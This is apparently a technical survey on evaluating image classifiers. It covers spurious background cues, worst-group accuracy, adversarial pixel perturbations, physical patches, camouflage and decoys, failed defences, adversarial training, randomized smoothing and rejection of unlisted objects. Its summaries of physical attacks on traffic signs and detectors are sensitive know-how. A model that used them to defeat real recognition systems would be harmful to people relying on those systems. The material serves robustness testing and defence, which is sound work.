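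Enlarging the pictures in ImageNet-A, an older test, and cropping them to the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. Some of the progress on the test may therefore reflect better framing rather than better recognition of unusual objects.

Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard from pictures that CLIP misclassified in all 324 versions of each picture. The dataset has 10,980 pictures from ImageNet and its distribution-shifted variants. CLIP scores about 2% because the pictures were selected this way. The best model they tested, EfficientNet-L2, scored 39.0%, compared with 88.4% on ImageNet. It takes pictures 800 pixels wide, and models with larger inputs generally did better, although they differed in other ways too. Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of the labels are wrong, so a score near 100% would be suspicious.

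### Animals in unexpected places

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested image-text models on real photographs of 45 kinds of animal. They used their dataset, CounterAnimal, to compare common backgrounds, such as snow for polar bears, with less common ones, such as grass.

| Model | Training images | Common background | Uncommon background | Drop in points |
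|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's collection | 73.1% | 56.6% | 17 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B, a filtered web collection | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 59.6% | 39.2% | 20 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet classifiers are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP models are. The comparison is unfair, though, because they kept the animals and backgrounds on which the CLIP model in the table's first row did badly, much as ImageNet-A's makers chose images that ResNet-50 misclassified. *From What to How* (2025) reports the opposite result, with CLIP more robust to misleading cues than linear classifiers, on a test that included 50 cues already known from ImageNet. The ranking seems to depend on where the cues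 come from. Within the CLIP family, larger models and models trained on better-filtered images had smaller drops, but more training images alone did not reliably help.

The uncommon-background photographs may also be harder for reasons other than their backgrounds. When Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with grey, one CLIP model's gap shrank only from 15.0 points to 8.5. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) hid groups of similar patches one at a time to see which region CLIP's answer depended on. They attributed only about 6% of the errors on common backgrounds and 7% of those on uncommon ones to the background. Confusion between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs, was far more common. Their method may miss cases where the background changes the answer only because the decision was close, but these results suggest that the background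 explains only part of the accuracy drop on CounterAnimal.

Agarwal and colleagues then built COVAR, which varies one factor at a time. An image-editing model placed objects from 33 ImageNet categories in 20 kinds of scene, and the group then changed the viewpoint, size, position and so on. Here are three of the 18 models they tested:

| Model | New backgrounds | Also a new viewpoint | Also a smaller object |
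|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 52.2% | 26.1% | 25.0% |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-SO | 63.3% | 34.1% | 36.9% |
| CLIP, ViT-H (DFN-5B) | 65.2% | 36.7% | 39.3% |

Changing the viewpoint and shrinking the object each lowered accuracy by more than 25 points, but for different reasons. For the largest of these models, the share of errors due to the background rose from 16% to 30% with smaller objects but hardly changed with a new viewpoint. When objects were small, the background caused 51% of the errors of a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches and 31% for a similar model with 16-pixel patches. This fits the pooling example, since a large patch is more likely to mix a small object with its surroundings. The editing model may also have altered some of the objects, so the accuracies are better for comparing factors than for predicting results on photographs.

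### Misleading cues in multimodal language models

A multimodal language model can also be misled when it answers questions about a scene. It might say the weather is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella, although the sun is visible. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected such cases in five steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures, and it got 11,225 wrong.
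2. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 of these errors as probably due to a misleading cue, and people agreed on 194.
3. For each one, a language model described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without.
4. An image generator made ten pictures of each scene.
5. The group kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

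On the 124 original questions, none of the 15 models tested beat the 40.7% expected from guessing. The best scored 37.9% and GPT-4o scored 15.3%. These scores are low partly because the questions were chosen from ones GPT-4o had got wrong. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test, and OpenAI's o4-mini did best on them, with 51.5%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored 64 to 85%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models need a new test.

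GPT-4o's accuracy on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9% when the prompt asked it to describe possible misleading features before answering. Fine-tuning on generated pictures helped more, even with cues absent from the training pictures, but it made the models worse at ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Original questions with new cues | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
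| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original questions with misleading cues | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with misleading cues | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that models rely on such shortcuts for some of their ordinary accuracy. Another possibility is that fine-tuning on pictures where the obvious answer is always wrong teaches a model to avoid obvious answers. The mixed training set reduced the loss but did not remove it. The test of new cues used only about 25 original questions at a time, so the gains are rough estimates. Anyone who fine-tunes a model this way should measure its accuracy on both kinds of question.

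### Accuracy by group

Suppose a tester has 800 photographs, and in one of every eight a bush partly hides the animal:

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal in full view | 700 | 670 | 95.7% |
| Animal partly hidden | 100 | 50 | 50.0% |
| All | 800 | 720 | 90.0% |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, here 50%. A classifier that scored 88% on both groups would have a lower average but would be much better for studying animals that live in dense cover.

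Waterbirds, a standard dataset for testing misleading backgrounds, consists of water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of water birds on water and 70.1% on land. For land birds, its accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. With equal numbers in each group, the average would be 87.0%, which obscures the much lower accuracy for water birds on land.

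The worst group's score also depends partly on luck. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90% in each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 pictures, the worst group will score about 81% on average. Testers should therefore choose the groups beforehand, give each one enough pictures, and retest the worst one on new pictures.

The important groups may not be known in advance. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that training a model to do well on the worst of the known groups can leave its performance on an omitted group no better, or worse, than ordinary training would. A simple way to find unlisted groups is to look through a sample of errors for shared features, such as rain or a particular camera.

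### A test procedure

1. **Describe the pictures.** For each one, record which listed objects it shows, how much of the frame the main object fills, how much of it is hidden, and the type of background. Accept any valid object as correct, unless the task requires a particular one.
2. **Crop to the object.** Compare accuracy on the whole picture, on a crop drawn by a person, and on a crop chosen by a detector. If only the person's crop helps, the detector needs work. If neither helps, the classifier probably can't recognise the object even when it is well framed. Try several margins, since Taesiri and colleagues found that CLIP needs some background.
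3. **Swap the background.** Paste each object onto backgrounds from its own category and from other categories, and compare these two sets with each other. Also test the backgrounds with no object, to see which answers they produce.
4. **Vary the size.** Shrink the object in steps while keeping the background fixed. Then enlarge the shrunken object to fill the frame. If accuracy recovers, the surroundings were the problem. If it doesn't, the object has probably lost too much detail.
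5. **Vary the covering.** Hide a quarter, a half and three quarters of the object with leaves or branches from the site, which are more realistic than LAION-C's shapes and stickers. As a control, paste the same leaves beside the object. A patch designed to fool the classifier belongs in a separate test of deliberate attacks.
6. **Report the groups.** Give the average, the accuracy and number of pictures for each group, and the worst group's accuracy with its margin of error. Include combinations such as small animals on unusual backgrounds. Check the main findings on unedited photographs, because pasted edges and mismatched lighting can cause errors of their own.

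## Testing images made to deceive

When someone chooses an input to cause an error, the relevant figure is the classifier's accuracy on the worst input that person can produce. Average accuracy can't show, for example, whether a poacher could find a jacket that fools a park's classifier.

How well a classifier resists images made to deceive it depends on what the attacker can change and how much they know. In a white-box test, the attacker has a full copy of the classifier, while in a black-box test they can only submit images and see the answers.

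### Small changes to every pixel

Most research concerns a deceiver who can change every pixel slightly. Let x be the picture, y its correct label, and δ a list of changes, one for each brightness value in x. The loss, L(x + δ, y), is a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the right answer. The most damaging change is

δ* = the δ that maximises L(x + δ, y), with every entry of δ between −ε and +ε

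Here ε is the size limit. For ImageNet it is usually 4/255, which means that no brightness value may move by more than 4 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Most people would not notice such a change. Then

robust accuracy = (images classified correctly under every permitted δ) ÷ (images tested)

Testers cannot try every δ, so they search for a damaging one and count the image as correctly classified if the search fails. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a better search may lower it. Clean accuracy is accuracy on the unaltered images.

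Tiny changes to an image can add up to a large effect because there are so many values to change. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 brightness values. Suppose a classifier scores "roe deer" 0.2 points above "fallow deer", and changing any one value from black to full brightness would shift that lead by only 0.001 points. Changing every value by 4/255 of the range, each in the direction that reduces the lead, would shift it by about 2.4 points, enough to put "fallow deer" ahead. With random directions, the shifts would mostly cancel, leaving about 0.006 points. Real networks aren't this simple, but the example shows why a classifier can tolerate random noise and still fail against a chosen change of the same size.

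Ordinary models have almost no robust accuracy. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large version of CLIP fell from 76.6% accuracy on ImageNet to 0% under attack at 4/255. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that the standard search, AutoAttack, reduces the accuracy of nearly all models without special training to below 10%.

### Patches, written words, camouflage and decoys

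A poacher can't edit the picture inside a camera but can change what the camera photographs. The deception then has to work after printing and as light, distance and angle change. A patch that is 60 pixels wide from two metres is 12 pixels wide from ten, and viewing it at an angle makes it narrower still.

Most tests of **patches** have used traffic signs. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. In *ITPATCH* (2024), Yuan, Li and colleagues used fluorescent ink that stays invisible until ultraviolet light shines on the sign. They report a 98.31% success rate in low light, though daylight would probably weaken the effect. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) notes that most such demonstrations used academic models and very few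 used commercial vehicles. High success rates in these demonstrations are therefore weak evidence about how well the attacks work against cars on the road.

**Written words** can mislead image-text models, which learn to connect pictures with text. In 2021, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI showed CLIP a single photograph of an apple with a paper label reading "iPod", and it gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7%. *SCAM* (2025) tests the effect more systematically, using photographs by nine people with different phones, handwriting and surroundings. Each scene comes in three versions: with a real written word, without it, and with a word added digitally. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the word, and the third shows whether digital editing is a fair substitute for pen and paper. The word has to be legible to the model, so distance and blur should weaken the effect.

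**Camouflage** covers much of the object's surface. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019) tested patterns on two car models in 120 photographs, taken in five places from 8 to 12 metres away and up to 45 degrees to either side. A detector found the plain cars every time but recognised the camouflaged ones as cars in only 29 photographs (24%), and in 26% of video frames. The 24% combines all the distances and angles, so it doesn't show at which of them the pattern stops working.

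**Decoys** are objects that lead a classifier to a wrong label. In 2018, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues 3D-printed a patterned turtle that an ImageNet classifier labeled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, and a turtle in only two. A baseball patterned to pass for an espresso was labeled as one in 59 of 100. The misleading item can also sit beside the object. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), altered posters on a wall made a classifier label the minivan parked in front of them a traffic light, and flowers in the background caused a spaniel to be labeled a "bearskin". The 2020 results are selected examples without success rates, so they show that such errors can happen but not how often.

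Anyone testing an object patterned to deceive a classifier should also photograph a plain version at the same distances and angles, and report the results for each combination separately. If the classifier also misses a plain jacket at 30 metres, missing the patterned one at that distance is not evidence that the pattern works.

### Defences that failed, and the tests that followed

The usual search for a damaging change relies on the gradient, which describes how the loss responds when each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. A defence can make this search fail without making the classifier more robust. For example, if software rounds the pixel values before classification, most tiny changes don't affect the loss. The gradient is then zero and the search fails, even though another kind of search can still find harmful changes.

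In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on spoiling the gradient in some way. The researchers defeated six of those completely and the other partly.

The lesson was to test each defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed specifically for that defence. This is hard to do well. Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 that many newer defences still failed, although some of their developers had tried to test them adaptively.

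Adaptive attacks take a lot of work and differ from one defence to the next, so they don't give comparable scores. AutoAttack was designed to address this by combining four searches, three that use gradients and one that uses only the model's outputs. An image counts as correct only if none of the four makes the model misclassify it. *RobustBench* (2020) reports that in a large study, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracies than the original papers for almost every defence. RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank models under identical limits on how much each image can be changed. For ImageNet, it uses 5,000 validation images and a limit of 4/255. The RobustBench website also invites adaptive attacks, with the aim of showing the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

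*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that at 8/255, the usual limit on pixel changes for small images, AutoAttack alters images so heavily that simple detectors catch nearly all of them. It also reports that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises. The first objection matters if the system has a detector that the attacker doesn't know about. An attacker who does know can look for a change that gets past both the detector and the classifier.

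### Adversarial training and its cost

The main defence that has held up is adversarial training, which trains the model on damaging changes to its own training images. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the sum over training images of [ max over permitted δ of L_θ(x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the deceiver's problem described earlier, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. For each batch of images, the software searches for changes that raise the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.

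Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite estimates that this search makes training take 3 to 30 times as long as usual. They reduced the computation by training mostly on small images with a one-step search, then briefly on larger images with a three-step search. This let them train a model with a billion parameters on a web collection of more than a billion images.

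| Model | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| MeanSparse Swin-L | ImageNet | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet and web images | 83.9% | 69.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | ImageNet and web images | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The MeanSparse figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), where MeanSparse is the most robust of 30 ImageNet models from RobustBench. The other figures come from Wang and colleagues, whose 71.0% appears to be the best published result, although it dates from January 2024. With 5,000 test images, the margin of error on that result is about 1.3 points, so the top two models may be equally robust.

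Even the best model therefore misclassifies 29% of images when an attacker can change each brightness value by up to 4 steps. Its robustness also depends on the type of limit. When Wang and colleagues instead limited the total change across the image, which allowed large changes to a few pixels, its accuracy was 46.7%.

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared the 30 RobustBench models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found an average loss of 8.5 points. Compared with the best ordinary ImageNet model, at 91.0%, the average loss was 17.9 points, but much of that comes from differences in architecture and training data. The robust ViT-g/14 is about 7 points below that model. Adversarial training would probably not be worth the lost accuracy for an ecologist identifying deer, since nobody is altering the images to fool the classifier and robustness to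 deceptive changes rarely carries over to natural shifts.

### Guarantees from random smoothing

Randomized smoothing can prove, within limits, that no damaging change to a picture exists, which a failed search for one can't do. The software makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and answers with the most common category.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the chance that a noisy copy gets the most common category, and p_B the chance for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change shorter than R can alter the answer, where

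R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. If σ is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then R is 0.64. The guarantee works because a small change shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the shifted cloud overlaps the old one and the vote can't change much.

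The guarantee is narrower than it may sound:

- **It covers only short changes.** Moving all 150,528 values by 4/255 gives a length of about 6.1, nearly ten times the R in the example. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet pictures at a length of 0.5. Spread evenly over a picture of this size, that is about a third of one brightness step per value.
- **It rarely covers physical deception.** Patches, written words and new camera angles usually produce changes far longer than R.
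- **It applies to the answer, right or wrong.** A classifier that reliably calls every deer a badger could have a large R on every picture.
- **It has a price.** The software must classify thousands of noisy copies to estimate p_A and p_B, and even then the guarantee holds only with high probability, not certainty. More noise can increase R but also makes the pictures harder to recognise.

### Robust accuracy on longer lists

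A longer label set gives the deceiver more wrong answers to aim for. When a tester adds a name to a marginal classifier such as CLIP, every change that fooled it before still does, so robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same. (Someone who can choose the added names has an even easier route, as the three nouns that cost CLIP over 50 points on CIFAR-10 showed.)

Adding categories to a supervised classifier requires retraining, which changes all its scores, so the effect on robustness has to be measured by experiment. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) trained networks on growing subsets of three small-image datasets and found that networks with more categories were easier to fool. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) found the same even with the total number of training images fixed at 10,000. The effect may be uneven, though. *Robustness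 from Simple Classifiers* (2020) merged categories in a ten-category task and found that reducing them to six improved robustness only a little, while reducing them to four or two improved it a lot.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves that, under certain assumptions about how the images arise, small changes become more likely to fool a classifier as the number of equally common categories grows. The smoothing formula also shows that removing a category can raise R. Suppose 60% of the noisy copies of a picture are classified as roe deer, 30% as fallow deer and 10% as badger. R is then 0.39σ. If the tester removes "fallow deer" and those votes go to roe deer, R rises to 1.28σ. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) found that, on CIFAR-10, the average R grew as the number of categories shrank.

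Results for the best models suggest the effect can be large. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy at 8/255, and the most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.1% and 44.8%. Attacks can therefore change about a fifth of the correct answers to wrong ones with 10 categories, and about two fifths with 100. However, CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per category, which may account for part of the difference.

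*From Attack to Defense* (2024) suggests that image size, as well as the number of categories, affects robustness. It found that two black-box attacks needed larger changes to fool ImageNet models than CIFAR models, even though ImageNet has more categories. Most of the experiments that vary the number of categories stop at ten. They support the direction of the effect, but they can't be used to forecast robust accuracy on 1,000 species.

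### Image-text and multimodal language models

Adversarial training also works for image-text models, and it seems to work better when used from the start of training than when added late. *Double Visual Defense* compares the original CLIP with FARE and TeCoA, two versions that other researchers fine-tuned adversarially on ImageNet, and with ΔCLIP, which was trained adversarially on web images from the start.

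| Model | Clean accuracy on ImageNet | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% |

ΔCLIP is also a larger model with different training data, so the early start may not explain all of the improvement. Its clean accuracy looks close to CLIP's on ImageNet, but on the unaltered photographs of ImageNet-A it scores 46.1% and CLIP scores 77.5%. A developer who replaced CLIP with ΔCLIP because of their ImageNet scores could lose a lot of accuracy on photographs like these.

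Some defences leave the model unchanged and correct its features at test time. In *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used this approach to raise a smaller CLIP model's accuracy under one standard attack from 1.1% to 50.0%, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. They note that earlier defences of this type often failed against adaptive attacks. Given the failures of 2018, the 50.0% should be treated as weak evidence of robustness unless the attack also targets the correction step.

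Multimodal language models inherit the weakness of their image encoders. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that uses CLIP's encoder, on four sets of questions about images. Its average accuracy fell from 54.5% to 0% under a strong attack at 8/255. With an adversarially trained encoder, it scored 51.9% on clean images and 25.9% under attack. Adversarially training the language part as well lowered accuracy on clean images to 49.4% and raised accuracy under attack to 30.2%.

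When Malik and colleagues gave the language model adversarial training but kept the ordinary encoder, clean accuracy dropped to 36.5% and accuracy under attack stayed at zero. The encoder apparently has to be made robust first, because the language model can't make up for features that are already wrong.

Another test added random noise to each picture before the ordinary model processed it. This raised accuracy under attack from near zero to roughly the level of the robust models, even when the attack accounted for the noise. The defense did not withstand a fully adaptive white-box attack, so it is useful mainly against attackers with limited knowledge.

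These figures are for answering questions, not for choosing from a list of categories, and LLaVA-1.5 is far behind current models. Outsiders can't run white-box tests on commercial models whose weights are secret. They can still run black-box tests, but a model may do well on one only because the search for deceptive images was too weak.

### Whether tiny pixel changes matter

Pixel changes are a much more realistic threat to a website that screens uploaded images than to a camera strapped to a tree. A person trying to deceive the website controls the file and wants people to see the original content, so replacing the whole picture would not help. Hardly anyone can edit the pixels of the camera's pictures, and a person who could would usually be able to replace the whole picture instead. The realistic threat to the camera is patches and camouflage.

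Defenders of pixel tests usually reply that the tests are worth running even when no one is trying to deceive the model, because they reveal which features it relies on. If a change that people can't see makes a model label a deer as a toaster, the model must be using patterns that people don't use, and those patterns could also mislead it on ordinary photographs.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, searched the unaltered ImageNet validation images for ones that an ordinary network misclassified but an adversarially trained network classified correctly. These made up 4.3 to 5.0% of the images, depending on the architecture. For ResNet-50 there were 2,140, and the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly once their finest detail was removed. So fine detail seems to cause some errors on unaltered images.

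However, any two networks disagree on some images, so the 4.3% overstates the problem. The 31.8% is about 680 pictures, or 1.4% of the validation set. The same filter also caused errors on about 15% of the pictures that both networks had classified correctly, or nearly 5,000. Fine detail helps ordinary classifiers far more often than it misleads them, at least on ImageNet. The reply is right that pixel tests reveal something about a model's features, but it doesn't follow that a model should stop using those features.

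High robust accuracy also doesn't mean that a model classifies images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. The design guarantees an average of 50%, because a person can agree with only one of the two classifiers, so the result shows only that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

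A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in making the images. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The images were still unusual, because Reznik and colleagues built them to make robust classifiers disagree, and the set covered only eight categories. But people found most of the images fairly easy to classify, and models with some of the best robust accuracies available often disagreed with them.

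## Testing objects that are not on the list

A classifier that must answer from its label set mislabels every object outside that set. This includes the objects in the few ImageNet validation images that show nothing on ImageNet's list. Researchers study this problem under the names open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection. The usual remedy is to score how familiar each image looks and reject those below a threshold. This catches many novel objects, but in one experiment the share it missed rose from 17% to 77% as the list grew from 50 to 1,000 categories.

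### Three kinds of score

The simplest score is the classifier's highest probability. Software turns the category scores into probabilities with the formula

probability of c = e^(score of c) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all k categories)

and rejects the image if the largest of them is too low. The energy score uses only the bottom half of the fraction:

energy score = ln(sum of e^(score) over all k categories)

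Suppose a classifier knows roe deer, fallow deer and badgers, and a camera photographs an escaped wallaby.

| Picture | Category scores | Highest probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe deer | 7.1, 6.9, 0.4 | 55% | 7.7 |
| Wallaby | 3.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 91% | 3.1 |

The wallaby doesn't match any category well, but it matches one much better than the other two. Because probabilities must add up to 100%, they reflect only the differences between the scores, so the classifier looks more certain about the wallaby than about the deer. The energy score also reflects how high the scores are, so here it ranks the two pictures correctly. The highest category score on its own, another common choice, would also rank them correctly.

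The third kind of score compares the image's encoding, f(x), with the encodings of training images. It may use the distance to the nearest few images or to the average of the nearest category. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this can help because a novel image may be far from every known example and still lie clearly on one category's side of the boundary, which gives it a high probability.

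However, distance scores can fail on very simple images. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested plain black, white and grey pictures, like those a camera with a blocked lens might produce. With one network trained on ImageNet, a standard distance score accepted all of them, while a score based on the highest probability rejected them all. With another network, which had first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, the same distance score also rejected them all.

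### Measuring rejection

The **area under the ROC curve**, or AUROC, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the share of known images the detector accepts against the share of novel images it wrongly accepts. The area equals the chance that a random known image scores higher than a random novel one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

The other common measure, **FPR95**, is the share of novel images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known images. A lower value is better.

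Neither measure gives the share of accepted images that are novel, which also depends on how common novel objects are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are novel, and the detector accepts 95% of the known images and 50% of the novel ones. It accepts 855 known and 50 novel images, so 5.5% of the accepted images are novel. If 500 of the 1,000 were novel, the share would be 34%. With 100 novel images, the detector also rejects 45 known images and 50 novel ones, so nearly half of the images it sets aside for a person show listed animals.

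### How a longer list weakens rejection

In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) trained a network on random selections of 50 to 1,000 ImageNet categories, with 700 images of each. They scored each image by its highest predicted probability and tested every version on the same four sets of novel images: plants from iNaturalist, two collections of scenes, and close-ups of textures. The average FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 categories to 76.94% with 1,000. In a stream where one image in ten is novel, this increase would raise the novel share of accepted images from 2.0% to 8.3%.

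The rise probably has two causes. First, with more categories, a novel object is more likely to resemble one of them. If each category independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching a given object closely enough for it to pass, the object would pass 5% of the time with 50 categories and 63% of the time with 1,000. Second, on a longer list, the classifier divides the probability for a known deer among more similar categories, so the tester must lower the threshold to keep accepting 95% of known images, which lets more novel objects pass. Huang and Li describe the problem geometrically, as a boundary between known and novel that has to enclose every category and so becomes more complicated as the list grows.

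Detection of unlisted objects worsened more when each category had fewer training images. When Huang and Li kept the total at 35,000 images, FPR95 on the iNaturalist plants rose by 57 points as the number of categories grew from 50 to 1,000, compared with 42 points when each category kept its 700 images.

The average of 76.94% is too high, however. Bitterwolf and colleagues later found that 59.5% of the pictures in Places, one of the two scene collections, contain something on ImageNet's full list, as do 25.6% of the texture pictures. A classifier is right to accept those pictures, but the test counts this as an error. With only 50 random categories, about one in twenty of these objects would be on the list, so this miscounting inflates the results much more for long lists than for short ones. The iNaturalist plant pictures are more reliable, because only 2.5% of them contain known objects.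 FPR95 still tripled on these pictures, from 21% to 63%.

As a remedy, Huang and Li sorted the 1,000 categories into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artefacts, and added an "others" option to each. They retrained the network's last layer so that a picture of a dog, for example, counts as "others" in every group except animals. The detector rejects an image if "others" gets a high probability in all eight groups. This lowered average FPR95 from 77% to 40% and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. The benefit disappeared when the groups were very small, and with 789 groups FPR95 was 81%.

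### Whether a longer list is still worth it

Huang and Li used the same novel images throughout, but in practice adding categories turns some novel objects into known ones. An ecologist needs to know whether this gain outweighs the classifier's weaker rejection of objects that are still novel.

The number of novel images a detector lets through is their number multiplied by its FPR95. Suppose 300 of 1,000 images show animals outside a 50-species list. At an FPR95 of 17.34%, the detector lets 52 of them through. With a 1,000-species list and an FPR95 of 76.94%, it lets fewer through only if fewer than 68 images show animals outside the longer list. If 20 do, about 15 get through, and if 100 do, about 77 get through. With the iNaturalist figures, the longer list has to cut the number of novel images to about a third.

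A longer list can be worthwhile even at the break-even point, because the classifier can now name many animals that it could previously only reject. But it will also confuse the original 50 species with the new ones more often. The ecologist's choice of which species to add matters most. Adding muntjac to a British list reduces the number of pictures that show novel animals, while adding 950 tropical species barely changes that number and gives each remaining novel animal more categories it could be mistaken for.

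Giving a look-alike its own category can also work much better than trying to reject it. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested a network with ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which include "sea lion" but not "fur seal". Even with the best rejection method in their study, the network failed to reject 98% of pictures of Galápagos fur seals. A related network with about 21,000 categories, including "fur seal", labelled 92% of the pictures correctly and only 6% as sea lions.

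Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that the similarity of novel categories to ImageNet's affects detection much more than their number. Testing on 10,000 random novel categories instead of 1,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points, while replacing categories unlike ImageNet's with similar ones lowered it by 5 to 6 points. The objects that a long list leaves out may therefore be few but hard to reject.

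### Whether better accuracy brings better rejection

Vaze and colleagues also argued that a good ordinary classifier may be enough to reject objects from novel categories. On small benchmarks, accuracy on known categories correlated with AUROC at 0.95. On ImageNet, across several families of networks, the correlation was 0.88 for novel categories similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. They then improved a simple classifier with longer training, more varied image alterations and softened labels. On a test with 20 known and 180 novel categories, its AUROC rose from the 57.7% reported earlier to 82.7%, about the same as the best specialised method.

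Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested the claim more strictly. They applied 21 rejection methods to 56 versions of one network, ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet in different ways. Rejection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard version, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it. The second correlation is so weak that it is better described as no relation than as a decline, but it still contradicts the idea that further gains in accuracy automatically improve rejection. Most of the versions below 76.2% had adversarial training, which lowers accuracy, so the improvement up to that point may partly reflect that training.

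*A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) offers an explanation for the original correlation. Across 396 classifiers, most rejection methods confused novel objects with known objects that the classifier got wrong. A more accurate classifier misclassifies fewer known objects, so its AUROC rises even if it is no better at detecting novel ones.

In Krumpl's results, using the highest probability as the score gave an AUROC of 90.7% when the known images were ones the classifier got right and 67.7% when they were ones it got wrong. If those two figures stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 76% to 90% would raise overall AUROC from 85.2% to 88.4%. GRAM, a method that checks whether patterns inside the network fall within the range seen in training, scored 89.7% on both groups, so higher accuracy would not improve its AUROC in this way.

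The best rejection method also depended on how the network was trained. Some methods that did very well on the standard ResNet-50 did much worse on versions trained with newer techniques. A rejection method's published results with one classifier are therefore weak evidence of how well it will work with another.

### Known objects in "novel" test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues looked through 400 random pictures from each of the sets commonly used to test ImageNet classifiers on novel images, and counted how many contained something on ImageNet's list of categories.

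| Test set | Pictures with known objects |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

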